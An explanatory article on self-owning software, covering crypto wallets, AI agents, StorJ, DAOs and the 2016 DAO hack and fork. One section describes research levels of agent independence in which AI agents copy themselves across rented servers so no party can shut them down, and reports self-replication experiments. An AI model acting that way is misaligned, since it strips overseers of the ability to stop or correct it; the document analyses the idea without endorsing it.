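# Self-owning software: DAOs, self-owning artworks and AI agents with crypto wallets

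## What it means for software to own itself

Self-owning software is a loose name for programs and organisations that hold their own money and, at least by design, have no human owner. People have tried to build them since about 2011. The attempts include artworks and a forest meant to own themselves, organisations that keep their funds and rules on a blockchain, and, from 2024, AI agents with cryptocurrency wallets.

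Saying that software "owns itself" can mean that no person can spend its money, rewrite its code or switch it off. It can also mean that no person legally owns it, or that it earns enough to pay its own bills. An attempt may meet one of these conditions but not the others, so each should be judged on who controlled it, who legally owned it, and whether its income covered its costs.

### One payment

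Suppose Bob wants to send Alice 1 ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of and whose past entries no single party can alter. A bank would debit Bob and credit Alice in its own books, but on Ethereum every computer in the network makes that change to its copy of the ledger.

Bob authorises the payment by having his software sign it with his private key, a secret number that goes with his account. Anybody can check from the signature that the holder of the key approved the payment, without learning the key. Bob also pays a fee. In an example from *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, the transfer takes 21,000 units of computing work at 200 billionths of an ETH each, or 0.0042 ETH in total, so Bob's balance falls by 1.0042 ETH. The network destroys most of the fee, and the remaining 0.00021 ETH goes to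 the validator, the computer that adds the payment to the ledger. After a while the entry becomes final, meaning that undoing it would take an attack costing many billions of dollars. A court cannot edit the ledger, though it can order Alice to send the money back.

A wallet is an address on the ledger that holds funds, together with the private key that controls it. (According to *Ethereum accounts*, the strict term is "account", and "wallet" means only the app through which people use one, but few writers on AI agents keep to that.) The funds never leave the ledger. The owner holds the key, and anyone who copies it can spend the funds. Opening a wallet is free and requires no proof of identity, so a program can have one. That is much of the reason people who wanted to give software its own money chose cryptocurrency over banks.

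Now suppose Bob sends his 1 ETH to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can hold funds and runs as written when somebody calls it. *Introduction to smart contracts* gives the example of a vending machine that sells cupcakes for 1 ETH each. When Bob pays, the code takes one cupcake from the machine's stock and credits it to him. The code also records the address that launched the contract as its "owner", but the owner can only refill the machine. Because the code has no function for withdrawing money, Bob's 1 ETH stays in the contract permanently, and neither the owner nor the contract itself can spend it. This is only a teaching example, but it is already an odd kind of self-ownership.

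Two limits restrict how independent a smart contract can be. It has no private key and cannot start a transaction, so it runs only when an outside transaction triggers it, and the sender of that transaction pays the fee. It also cannot read data from beyond the ledger, such as the weather or the price of timber, unless an outside service (an "oracle") supplies it. A contract can, however, divide power among people. For example, a multisignature contract might release funds only when four of seven key-holders sign.

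A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, and it may carry votes, a claim on income, or nothing at all. *ERC-20 Token Standard* sets out the usual design, in which a token is a smart contract with a list of balances. To pay Alice in tokens, Bob calls that contract, and its code lowers his balance and raises hers. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep the value of a currency, usually one US dollar. It spares Alice the swings in the price of ETH, but it makes her rely on a company again. Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, can block any address from sending or receiving its coins, and its published policy is to do so when a legal order requires it or when the security of the coin's network is at risk.

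Alice need not be a person. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* describes an AI agent as software that takes instructions in ordinary language, uses a language model to plan the steps, and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. Suppose Alice is an agent that sells drawings. Bob's 1 ETH arrives in its wallet, and the agent spends part of it on the server where it runs. Unlike the vending machine, the agent can start a payment by itself, but it also runs on an ordinary computer that somebody can switch off.

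### Control, legal ownership and breaking even

Control is the practical power to spend an entity's money, change its code or switch it off. Different people and companies can hold these powers. With the drawing agent, one person might have a copy of the wallet key and another the password to the code, while a cloud company runs the server and Circle can freeze the stablecoins.

Legal ownership is a matter of who holds the property, and answers for it, before a court. A thief who copies Bob's key controls his ETH but does not own it. Courts have had some trouble fitting crypto into old categories of property. In England and Wales an Act that received Royal Assent on 2 December 2025 settled part of the question. According to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, a thing can now be property even though it fits neither of the two traditional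 categories, and the courts are to work out the details. That tells a court that Bob's ETH can have an owner. Whether a program can be that owner depends on legal personality, the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. The computer scientists Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, note that legal systems at present do not recognise AI software as an actor in its own right and look instead to its developers, deployers or operators. (An operator is the person or company that launches, funds or maintains an agent.)

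The break-even condition is simpler to state: expected income is at least equal to operating cost over the same period.

The drawing agent can meet any one of these without the others. Suppose its developer, Carol, puts the key where nobody can read it and gives up every means of changing the code or stopping the server. The software now controls its money, but a court may well still regard Carol as the owner, and if nobody buys drawings the wallet will run out. Or suppose a legislature lets the agent hold property in its own name, while a human trustee keeps the key and the off switch, and again nobody buys drawings. The agent then owns property it can't control, like a small child with an inheritance. Finally, suppose Carol owns everything and holds the key, and the drawings earn twice what the server costs. Covering its costs doesn't make the agent self-owning, any more than it does a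 profitable snack machine.

### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues offer the most explicit definition of what an independent AI agent would be. A self-sovereign agent, in their sense, is a long-lived AI system that keeps itself running on resources it obtains and budgets for itself, and that makes its own plans and decisions and carries them out online, with no human needed to keep it going. They break this into four properties:

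- **Operational independence:** it works without a human overseeing it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it can earn, manage and spend enough to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

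The list does not include legal ownership, so an agent could have all four properties whether or not someone legally owns it. Qu and colleagues discuss legal status separately, as a question of who should be held liable when such an agent does harm.

They also divide independence into four levels. At Level 1, the agent uses tools and works through long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computers and money. The sponsor can shut it down by stopping the process or cancelling its credentials. At Level 2, the agent controls its own funds and its income covers its costs. It still depends on one host, or on an account that someone opened with proof of identity, so shutting down that host stops the agent however much money it has.

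A Level 3 agent gets round this by copying itself. It rents new machines and transfers its keys, instructions and memory to them. The agent then survives as a family of copies rather than a single program, as long as new copies start up faster than others can take them down, which Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and keep the ones that work, so that a new rule on some platform does not shut down every copy at once.

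Agents that copy themselves might handle money in three ways. Each copy might keep its own wallet. All the copies might share one wallet with the developer, who could then stop them all by emptying it. Or each copy might keep a private wallet but pass part of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, which is plausible. If they do, the first agents able to copy themselves would probably still have a human with a financial interest in them and, where the wallet is shared, control over their money.

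Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and it is unclear how close agents are to Level 3. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), cites one experiment in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In another, models managed many of the separate steps of copying themselves to outside computers, such as launching cloud servers, but not the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle, and a crypto wallet does not help an agent pass them.

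### When income covers costs

The threshold for Level 2 is a formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

R is the agent's total revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over good and bad periods. The terms on the right are the costs over the same period. The table lists each cost with an invented daily figure for the drawing agent.

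| Symbol | What it covers | Illustrative cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| C_inf | Running the language model | $6.00 |
| C_tool | Outside tools and paid services | $1.00 |
| C_cloud | Server rental and storage | $2.00 |
| C_tx | Blockchain transaction fees | $0.10 |
| C_retry | Work wasted on failures and repeated attempts | $1.50 |
| | **Total** | **$10.60** |

If the agent earns $8 a day, it loses $2.60 a day, and a wallet that starts with $100 lasts 38 days. To cover its costs, the agent must raise its income by about a third or cut its model bill from $6 to $3.40 a day. Getting everything right the first time would save only $1.50 a day, which is not enough. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's figure of about one dollar an hour to run the model MiniMax M2.5 under certain configurations, so the $6 model bill would buy roughly six hours of work a day.

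An agent can satisfy the formula on average and still run out of money. Suppose it gets its costs down to exactly $8 a day and earns one $240 commission a month. If the commission comes late, the $100 wallet is empty on the thirteenth day. Qu and colleagues therefore assume that an agent keeps reserves. The formula also treats all revenue alike, whether it comes from customers or from selling a token to speculators. Qu and colleagues say such token sales are the only source of income for most of the wallet-holding agents so far, a group that began with the chatbot Truth Terminal.

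There is little evidence on whether agents can earn enough from work to cover their costs, and the same researchers have interpreted it in two ways. In a draft of March 2026, Qu and colleagues took benchmarks including the Remote Labor Index, which is built from real freelance projects, as evidence that agents could cover their costs on a range of tasks. A month later they used the same index to show how limited agents still were, because a leading agent had completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Both readings can be right. If a job pays $200 and the agent succeeds once in forty attempts, each attempt earns $5 on average, and the agent breaks even as long as an attempt costs no more than that. But the thirty-nine customers whose jobs failed will complain, and the platform may close the agent's account. Models have also improved a great deal since those tests, so the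 2.5% is a lower bound on what they can do now.

Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but they give no figure for its costs. The revenue works out at ten cents a post or less, so the agent made a profit only if each post cost under ten cents to write and publish.

They reply to sceptics that an agent only needs to make money in one narrow line of work, or some of the time. The point about narrow work seems sound. Working some of the time is harder than it looks, because an agent that shuts down to save money needs something to wake it up, and somebody has to pay for that too.

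### What a wallet adds

Companies that sell wallets and payment services for AI agents often advertise them as making agents autonomous. Allen and colleagues call this a misconception and trace it to two meanings of "autonomous". In AI research, an autonomous system acts on what it perceives and has learned rather than following fixed rules. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous because it resists tampering, censorship and shutdown. Allen and colleagues call the first intelligence autonomy and the second execution autonomy. The cupcake machine has execution autonomy but no intelligence, while the drawing agent has a good deal of intelligence autonomy but can be turned off by whoever administers its server.

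A wallet lets an agent pay and trade without a human approving each step, but it doesn't make the agent more intelligent or harder to shut down. Allen and colleagues add that conventional financial systems can offer programs the same automation.

How much freedom a wallet gives an AI agent depends on how the operator sets it up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) makes the more general point that an agent's autonomy comes from the configuration of the system, not from the list of tools. Anyone who has a bare private key has complete power over the funds. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls bare keys a poor fit for agents and recommends wallets with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients and a way to revoke access in an emergency. An operator who sets a cap of $20 a day and can cancel the agent's access at any moment keeps control of the money while the agent makes the payments.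 An agent's skill doesn't determine its autonomy either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user, from capability, how well it performs on tests, and finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability.

Qu and colleagues put more weight on the wallet. They call it a necessary component, though it can be necessary and still far from sufficient. They reason that anyone who holds the key can spend the money, with no need for a verified identity, and that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the blockchain itself. But the strength of this argument depends on what the wallet contains. Allen and colleagues report that agents pay each other overwhelmingly in stablecoins, which give them a predictable unit of account. The issuers of the main stablecoins can and do freeze them, so an agent with all its savings in USDC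 could lose the use of them through one legal order. No issuer can freeze ETH, but its price changes against the dollar, and most of an agent's bills are in dollars. If the price of ETH fell by a fifth on the first day, the drawing agent's $100 would last 30 days instead of 38.

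## 2011–2015: the first proposals for software with its own money

The idea of a program that pays its own costs is older than Bitcoin. In *autonomous agents*, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, the cryptographer Adam Back (1998) described a market where programs would rent computing time, bandwidth and disk space. The programs would either send their profits to their creators or spend them on spreading to more machines. Back did not specify what the programs would pay with.

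In Daniel Suarez's thriller *Daemon* (2006), a program outlives its creator and uses shell corporations that hold the dead man's fortune. Reason's *Jerry Brito on the Coming Robotic World* calls this device improbable. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, made the shell corporations unnecessary because a wallet, unlike a bank account, needs no named holder. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine* and later Ethereum, called Bitcoin an API for money in *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (2013). An API is an interface through which one program uses another.

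A December 2013 post on the blog 250bpm argued that owning money gives a program something like the legal status of a person, because suppliers will carry out the wishes of anything that can pay them. That claim is too strong, because although a company that accepts coins for a server has made a sale, a court could still ask who the customer was.

### StorJ

Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, posted the first detailed design in a forum discussion that a user called julz had started in 2011. Maxwell's (2011) *StorJ* (pronounced "storage") describes a file-storage service that runs itself. The Bitcoin Wiki dates the text to 6 December 2011. Jeff Garzik, another Bitcoin developer, reprinted it on his blog on 7 January 2013 in *StorJ, and Bitcoin autonomous agents*, where he called the design theoretically possible (Garzik, 2013). A year later he added that the cryptocurrency project named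 Storj is unrelated.

A customer sends at least enough bitcoin for 24 hours of hosting and one download, then uploads a file. Each day of storage and each byte of traffic reduces the balance. The program refuses downloads once the balance falls below zero, and deletes the file if the balance stays negative too long. Anyone may top up the balance, so a stranger can keep a file online.

The program pays for its server out of these fees. It can also buy a domain name, advertising, or a new page design from freelance workers. It chooses between designs with an A/B test, showing the old page to some customers and the new one to others, then keeping whichever brings in more business.

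An instance with money to spare rents another server and installs a copy of itself. Maxwell saw that the program could not find unfamiliar hosting companies on its own, "due to a lack of sufficiently powerful AI", so he had it buy that knowledge from people:

1. The program announces that it wants to expand, and people offer scripts for installing it on a new host. Whoever makes an offer also puts up the full cost of the new copy and a little more, so a bad script costs its seller money.
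2. The program pays the new host the minimum and tests the copy, which Maxwell calls its child.
3. If the child passes, the parent sends it customers. At first the parent relays their traffic and watches what happens. The child pays over a share of its profits.
4. If the child stops paying or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the funds.
5. If the child proves itself, the parent repays the investor with interest, keeps something for itself, and gives up its control over the child.

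Whether StorJ would make a profit depends on how much storage it sells and at what price. It runs no language model, so it avoids the largest expense in the drawing agent's budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that it spends $80 a month: $60 on a server, $5 on its name and advertising, and $15 on scripts and designs. At 5 cents per gigabyte per month, it breaks even when customers store 1,600 gigabytes. At 2,400 gigabytes, it takes in $120 and has $40 left over. If a commercial rival then forces the price down to 3 cents, its income drops to $72 and it loses $8 a month.

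Copying is harder to finance. Suppose an investor covers the $120 a child loses before it has enough customers, and the child then passes its whole $40 monthly surplus to its parent. Four months of surplus come to $160, which repays the investor with 10% interest and leaves the parent $28. If one child in four fails and the investor loses the whole stake in it, an investor who backs four children spends $480 and gets back $396. To break even, the investor needs interest of a third, or $160 back from each successful child, which leaves the parent nothing. Maxwell's answer is that the parent supplies its children with customers, which no ordinary start-up gets, but that helps only while the parent has customers to spare.

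Maxwell also suggested that an instance of StorJ could form a corporation by filling in web forms, and that its child would start as a subsidiary. The child's users would later become its legal owners, under a charter that left them little authority, so StorJ would have human owners but no human in control. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American company law could go further and leave out the human owners.

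### A car that owns itself

Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer and Bitcoin developer, applied the idea to a physical machine, the car. He spoke about machines as economic agents at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013. Duivestein (2014) lists the talk as "Future of Money (and everything else)" in *The Future of Money*. In an interview for the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, Hearn described the self-owning car as a thought experiment, not something he was trying to build.

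The car is a driverless taxi. A passenger's phone announces a journey on an open marketplace that Hearn named Tradenet, and nearby cars bid for it at prices based on their distance and fuel. The passenger or the phone weighs each car's price against its record of completing rides. The car spends its fares on fuel, insurance and repairs. It also hires programmers to improve its software, and tries each update on half of its rides before keeping it. When demand falls, it can park and switch itself off, or drive to another city to look for passengers. A car that cannot pay for fuel goes bankrupt, and somebody salvages it.

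Several cars pool their surplus to order a new one from a factory. The new car pays them part of its profits until it has repaid what Hearn called a birth loan, and after that it owns itself.

The break-even condition is stricter for a self-owning car than for StorJ, because the car must pay for its own replacement, while StorJ would only rent its servers. If a car cost $30,000 and lasted five years as a taxi (both figures are invented), it would have to earn $6,000 a year above its running costs to buy one replacement. At $3,000 a year, it would cover its running costs but wear out with only half the price of a new car saved. Hearn wanted to program the cars to make only a small profit, which would keep fares low, but that profit would still have to cover the cost of a replacement.

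David Bailey, a professor at Aston Business School who studies the car industry, objected that large fleets would still out-compete single cars through economies of scale in production and purchasing. In the example, a 10% bulk discount would save a fleet $600 per car per year. Hearn himself expected companies such as Google and Uber to dominate, and he presented the self-owning car as a reaction against that trend. Neither the objection about scale nor the question of who would sign the insurance policy is answered in the interview.

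### Companies without managers

In September 2013 the idea became known as the decentralised (or distributed) autonomous corporation, or DAC. Stan Larimer, who was working on the cryptocurrency BitShares, credits the name to his colleague Daniel Larimer. According to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021), cryptocurrency enthusiasts used the term informally on forums, and it spread more widely in 2013.

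Buterin (2013), in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, observed that factories had automated workers' jobs but not managers' jobs. He proposed automating management instead, by turning a company's mission into code that would earn revenue, pay people for the jobs only people can do, and find its own hardware. He described Bitcoin as a crude prototype. It had 21 million "shares" and paid its workforce 25 bitcoins about every ten minutes, but it had almost no information about the world except the time.

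In *Bootstrapping a Decentralized Autonomous Corporation, Part 3* (2013), the last of three articles, Buterin also named three areas where such companies might survive on merit: natural monopolies, where a human owner would be tempted to overcharge; services that break the law; and networks that are more efficient than a central provider. His worked example, a company issuing identity documents, would have needed so many trusted people to check faces and fingerprints that he settled for a hybrid of software and human support.

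### Where to keep the key

If the company's code runs on one computer, the owner of that computer can switch it off or take the money. Buterin proposed running it on many computers, as Bitcoin does. But every computer in the Bitcoin network has the same data, and a company's wallet key must stay private. Larimer (2013), in *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, concluded that an open-source DAC "can't keep a secret", so it could not have a wallet of its own and should deal only in assets on its own blockchain.

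Buterin thought the key could be split among many computers. The simplest method is an address that needs signatures from any 501 of 1,000 computers, but 501 signatures of about 70 bytes each come to 35 kilobytes, and Bitcoin's standard software rejected anything above 10,000 bytes. He preferred secure multiparty computation, in which each computer holds a fragment of the key and any 501 can jointly produce one ordinary signature without assembling it. The work grows with the cube of the number of computers, so ten need about a thousand steps and a thousand need about a billion, which he judged near the practical limit.

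Even when the key is split, an attacker can pose as several thousand separate computers, join the company, and hold a majority of the fragments. Buterin suggested requiring a deposit, for example 100 bitcoins per computer. With 1,000 honest members, an attacker would then have to deposit more than 100,000 bitcoins to hold a majority.

StorJ had the same weakness more obviously, since each copy runs on a rented machine. Amiller (2012), in *Talk:Agent*, a comment on the Bitcoin Wiki, pointed out that the host can read the key from the program's memory. Cryptographers had proved in 2001 that no general method can hide a secret inside a running program. On this view, StorJ could safely rent disk space from strangers but not a computer to run a copy of itself, which Maxwell's scheme of reproduction requires. Maxwell had proposed copying wallets only to hosts with a long honest record and splitting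 funds between them, which limits the loss but doesn't prevent it.

The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* page describes a method that relies on hardware instead. The parent copies its code to the new server without any money. Inside a protected area of the processor, the child generates its own key and encrypts it so that only the same code on the same machine can use it. The chip then sends the parent proof of which program created the key, and the parent checks this proof before sending the child its starting funds. The method requires trust in the chip's maker rather than the host, and the page describes it as safe enough for sums that are not extremely large.

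### People at the centre, people at the edges

By 2014 writers were using "DAC", "DAO" and "autonomous agent" more or less interchangeably. Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, tried to sort them out on 6 May of that year. He asked whether people or automation make the decisions at the centre of an entity, and whether people or automation do the work at its edges. For entities with capital of their own, this gives four kinds:

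| | People at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation at the centre** | DAO | AI, or a full autonomous agent |
| **People at the centre** | Ordinary organisation, or a decentralised organisation (DO) if its rules run on a blockchain | Robots under human management |

An entity with automation at the centre but no capital is only a decentralised application; the file-sharing network BitTorrent is an example. Following Daniel Larimer's usage, a DAC is a DAO that pays dividends.

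Buterin distinguished DAOs from AI in reply to people who thought Bitcoin was not smart enough to count as a DAO. If a DAO had to think for itself, he argued, it would be no different from an AI. He proposed that an AI is completely autonomous, whereas a DAO depends on many people acting within a protocol it defines. A DAO could therefore be quite stupid, and unlike an AI of that kind, it could already exist in 2014.

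The line between a DAO and a DO was harder to draw, because whoever controls the information a program uses to decide also controls the decision. Buterin's test was whether members regard a majority colluding to choose an outcome as a malfunction, as in a DAO, or as how the organization is meant to work, as in a DO. Bitcoin failed this test once in 2013, when two versions of its software disagreed and the ledger split. The operators of the large mining pools agreed in a chat room which branch to abandon, and six hours later the branch they kept had won. Buterin still classed Bitcoin as a DAO, with a flaw.

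Most organisations that now call themselves DAOs, beginning with The DAO in 2016, let token holders vote on what to do with the money. This puts people at the centre, so by the 2014 definition they are DOs. In January 2026, Buterin criticised that design as inefficient and easy to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

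StorJ is also hard to classify. Buterin listed a self-copying cloud service among autonomous agents, which need no particular human involvement, but Maxwell's version has to hire people whenever it needs a new kind of host. StorJ moves further from DAO to AI as it becomes able to do more of that work itself.

### Paying for work and accepting new code

A program that hires people needs a way to check whether they did the job. Bitcoin Wiki contributors proposed that a mediator hold the payment and release it only if an A/B test on, say, 10% of users favours the new work. This suits a page design, which can be judged by the number of uploads. But Buterin noted that the jobs a company most needs humans for are harder to measure, such as discovering a useful new service for it to connect to. His fallback was to give people shares, so that they would all gain when the price rose, as Bitcoin's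 holders do. He doubted, however, that other companies would attract followers as devoted as Bitcoin's.

New code is the most dangerous thing such a program can buy, because it may empty the wallet. Maxwell proposed testing new code in simulation and making the accounting module unchangeable, but he conceded that malicious code might detect the simulation and behave well until its release. In his design, a parent program therefore sends fewer customers to a modified child than to an exact copy. The wiki's version keeps new code in a sandbox until enough long-standing customers have reviewed and signed it, after which the code may alter the program in any way. This gives customers control of the program, and an attacker could gain that control by posing as many customers.

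In Maxwell's proposal, people would find new hosts for the program until AI improved. Buterin listed more tasks that were hard for computers: learning that a service exists, coping when it changes or closes, and rewriting the company's own code. He placed the ability to enter new industries one step short of full AI. These proposals did not rely on AI to keep keys secret. A host that can read a program's memory can copy its keys and spend its money, however capable the program is.

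## 2016–2026: The DAO and the organisations that followed it

Ethereum opened to the public on 30 July 2015. Its smart contracts can hold money without a private key, so an organisation that exists entirely on the ledger has no key for a dishonest host to copy. Nine months later, a group of developers used smart contracts to launch The DAO, an investment fund with no directors or employees. The name still causes confusion because "DAO" also refers to the whole class of organisations.

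### The design

Christoph Jentzsch, the main programmer, released the code publicly. In a white paper on the design, Jentzsch (2016) offered the code to people who wanted to work together without forming a company and to registered companies that wanted to automate their bylaws.

The token sale opened on 30 April 2016 and ran for 28 days. Buyers sent ether to the contract and received tokens, initially 100 per ether. Late buyers paid more, and the surplus went into a side account called extraBalance. By the end, more than 18,000 token holders had a fund of about 11.5 million ether, worth over $150 million and roughly 14% of all ether in existence. On 17 May the largest investor held less than 4% of the tokens, and the top 100 held just over 46%.

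Once the sale closed, the fund was to invest as follows:

1. A contractor submits a proposal with an amount, a payment address and terms for paying money back.
2. Curators, who are volunteers, check that the contractor is who they claim to be and that the project is legal. They then add the address to a whitelist.
3. Token holders vote, with one vote per token.
4. If the proposal passes, the contract pays the contractor.
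5. Profits return to the contract, which shares them among the holders.

Managers do not always spend other people's money in the owners' interest, which economists call the principal–agent problem. The DAO addressed this by having the owners make every spending decision themselves.

A group with 53% of the votes in The DAO could propose to pay the whole fund to itself, and the other 47% could not outvote it. Jentzsch called this robbing the minority, and his remedy was to let holders split off. A holder could propose to leave, name a new curator, wait at least a week, and move a share of the ether proportional to their tokens into a "child DAO" that ran the same code. Nobody could take money out of a child DAO during its first 27 days.

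*A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO*, which appeared in late May 2016 before the sale ended, warned that the rules favoured yes votes. Holders who voted on a proposal could not leave until the vote closed, so those who expected the project to lose money did better to stay silent and keep the right to leave. If 40 holders with equal stakes liked a proposal and 60 disliked it, but 45 of the 60 did not vote, the proposal would pass by 40 votes to 15. The paper also warned that holders who split off were open to attack, and it urged a pause in whitelisting proposals until these problems were fixed.

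Two arrangements were hard to reconcile with the idea of a fund without people in charge. The founders set up a Swiss company, DAO.Link, to sign agreements with ordinary suppliers, because a contract on a ledger cannot. One of the first ventures in line for the fund's money was Slock.it, a German start-up in which Jentzsch and his brother Simon were both involved.

### The theft

On 9 June 2016 the blockchain entrepreneur Peter Vessenes described the recursive call, a flaw that affected many Ethereum contracts. Three days later Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's leading figures, said publicly that the funds were safe. By 14 June programmers had proposed fixes, but The DAO's members first had to approve them, and on 17 June somebody began to empty the fund.

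The attacker used the split. When a holder split off, the code did three things in this order:

1. It worked out the holder's share and moved that much ether to the child DAO.
2. It paid the holder any reward that was due, by calling the holder's address.
3. It set the holder's token balance to zero.

An address can belong to a smart contract, and calling a contract runs its code. The attacker's contract responded to step 2 by calling the split function again, before step 3 had run. The code looked up the balance, found it unchanged, and paid the same share a second time. The amount came from a simple formula:

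$$\text{payment} = b \times \frac{S}{T}$$

Here b is the number of tokens the caller holds, S is the ether in the fund and T is the total number of tokens. The DAO recorded S and T only once for each split, so the payment did not shrink as the fund emptied. The table shows a hypothetical case with a stake worth 100 ether and 20 nested calls.

| Call | Ether moved by The DAO's code | Ether moved if the code had cleared the balance first |
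|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 100 | 0 |
| 3rd to 20th | 100 each time | 0 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **100** |

Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, so one chain of calls could multiply a stake by only about 30. Step 3 should then have wiped out the attacker's tokens, but the last call in the chain had moved them to a second account, so step 3 cleared an empty account. The attacker moved the tokens back and started again. In the example, ten rounds would turn a stake of 100 ether into 20,000.

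The attack took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) pointed out the same day that auditors already knew about this type of flaw. The DAO's programmers had corrected it in another part of the code. Each function looked harmless when reviewed alone, and the danger came from how they worked together.

The next day Fortune (2016) quoted an open letter whose writer claimed to be the attacker. The writer said they had found a feature "where splitting is rewarded with additional ether" and had "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether. Some members of the Ethereum community called the attack unethical but valid under the rules as written. Their position follows if the code is the entire agreement between the holders, because the attacker then did what the agreement allowed and nobody has any other contract to appeal to.

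### The fork

The attacker's ether was stuck in a child DAO for 27 days. That gave everyone else time to act.

Volunteers organised by Griff Green, The DAO's community manager, started by draining what was left of the fund before other thieves could copy the method. A Fortune article (2016) describes them as stealing the money back and calls the effort partially successful. Recovering the rest required a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that older versions of its software reject.

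*To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) explained how the fork would work. The programmers listed The DAO, its child DAOs and their side accounts. At block 1,920,000, a set future point in the ledger, the network would transfer all the ether in those accounts to a recovery contract. Holders could then withdraw 1 ether for every 100 tokens. The transfer needed no signature from the attacker and did not run The DAO's code. Everyone who installed the new software would accept the changed balances.

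Wilcke, a lead developer at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that paid for much of Ethereum's development, wrote that the Foundation could not make such a decision by itself. It used a poll called Carbonvote, in which people voted with their ether, to choose the default setting in its software. People voted with only 4.5 million of the 82 million ether, or 5.5%. Of the ether voted, 87% favoured the fork. A single address supplied about a quarter of the yes votes, but without it the fork would still have had 84%. The organisers held the poll at short notice, and it is weak evidence of what the holders of the other 94.5% wanted.

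The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 12 million ether had moved and that roughly 85% of miners, the computer operators who then added blocks to the ledger, were working on the new version. The recovery contract had already returned about 4.5 million ether to holders, and the curator controlled about 463,000 more.

A minority carried on with the old ledger, where the theft still stood, and named it Ethereum Classic. Its declaration holds that "code is law" and that nobody may reverse a transaction for any reason. It also criticises the organisers for calling Carbonvote unofficial and then relying on it, and for leaving out replay protection. Without that protection, a payment signed for one ledger could also take effect on the other, and people lost coins that way.

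People could still interfere with Ethereum Classic, which kept the old ledger. In August 2016 Green's group sent 2.9 million recovered Classic coins to the exchange Poloniex, which froze 86% of them for about three weeks. In January 2019 and August 2020, attackers gathered more than half of Ethereum Classic's mining power, enough to override its rule against reversing transactions. They rewrote recent parts of the ledger and spent the same coins twice. The 2019 attack took about $1.1 million.

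No one held a key to The DAO, and its code gave no one the power to cancel a split. The fork showed that developers, miners and exchanges could still act together to change what the code had done, without going through The DAO. The Foundation's choice also mattered. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed its resources to the new ledger, which kept the name Ethereum.

Supporters of the fork can fairly reply that nobody forced it on anyone, since each miner chose which software to run and the dissenters kept a working ledger. The case was also unusual because the fund held 14% of the currency, which gave many of the people who ran the network a personal interest in rescuing it. No such rescue protects or threatens a program that holds a few hundred thousand dollars.

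### The securities ruling

In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a report on its investigation of The DAO. It concluded that the tokens were securities, the legal category that includes company shares, so any sale to Americans had to be registered or qualify for an exemption. The SEC said that whether other tokens were securities would depend on the facts and economic realities of each case, regardless of the terminology or technology the sellers used. It brought no charges over The DAO.

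The finding depended partly on whether The DAO had managers. Under American law an investment counts as a security when people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. The SEC rejected the idea that voting on projects made the efforts the holders' own. Holders could vote only on projects the curators had approved, and they relied on Slock.it and the curators to make the venture work. Thousands of scattered holders who did not know each other's names could hardly organise themselves to control Slock.it or the curators.

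### How later DAOs work

The exchanges Poloniex and Kraken stopped trading The DAO's tokens before the end of 2016, and for a while few people tried to start another DAO. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues, 2025) traces the revival of interest to 2018, when MakerDAO, which manages the stablecoin Dai, began voting on the blockchain. Other lending and trading services followed. These DAOs mostly run something that already exists, such as an exchange made of smart contracts. Their members vote on changes to its code and on spending from its common fund, the treasury.

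In the most automatic arrangement, a proposal is a piece of code. Token holders vote on it for several days, usually with one vote per token. If it passes, a governance contract runs the code, which moves the money. The exchange Uniswap uses such a contract, called Governor Bravo.

Other DAOs vote on Snapshot, a website that collects votes without putting each one on the blockchain. People with keys then carry out the result. They often hold the treasury in a multisignature contract, which lets them spend the money without a vote if enough of them sign. They can also ignore a vote that has passed, though members may have good reasons to trust them. Meneguzzo and colleagues reserve the term "fully automated" for DAOs where a passed vote triggers the code with no further signature.

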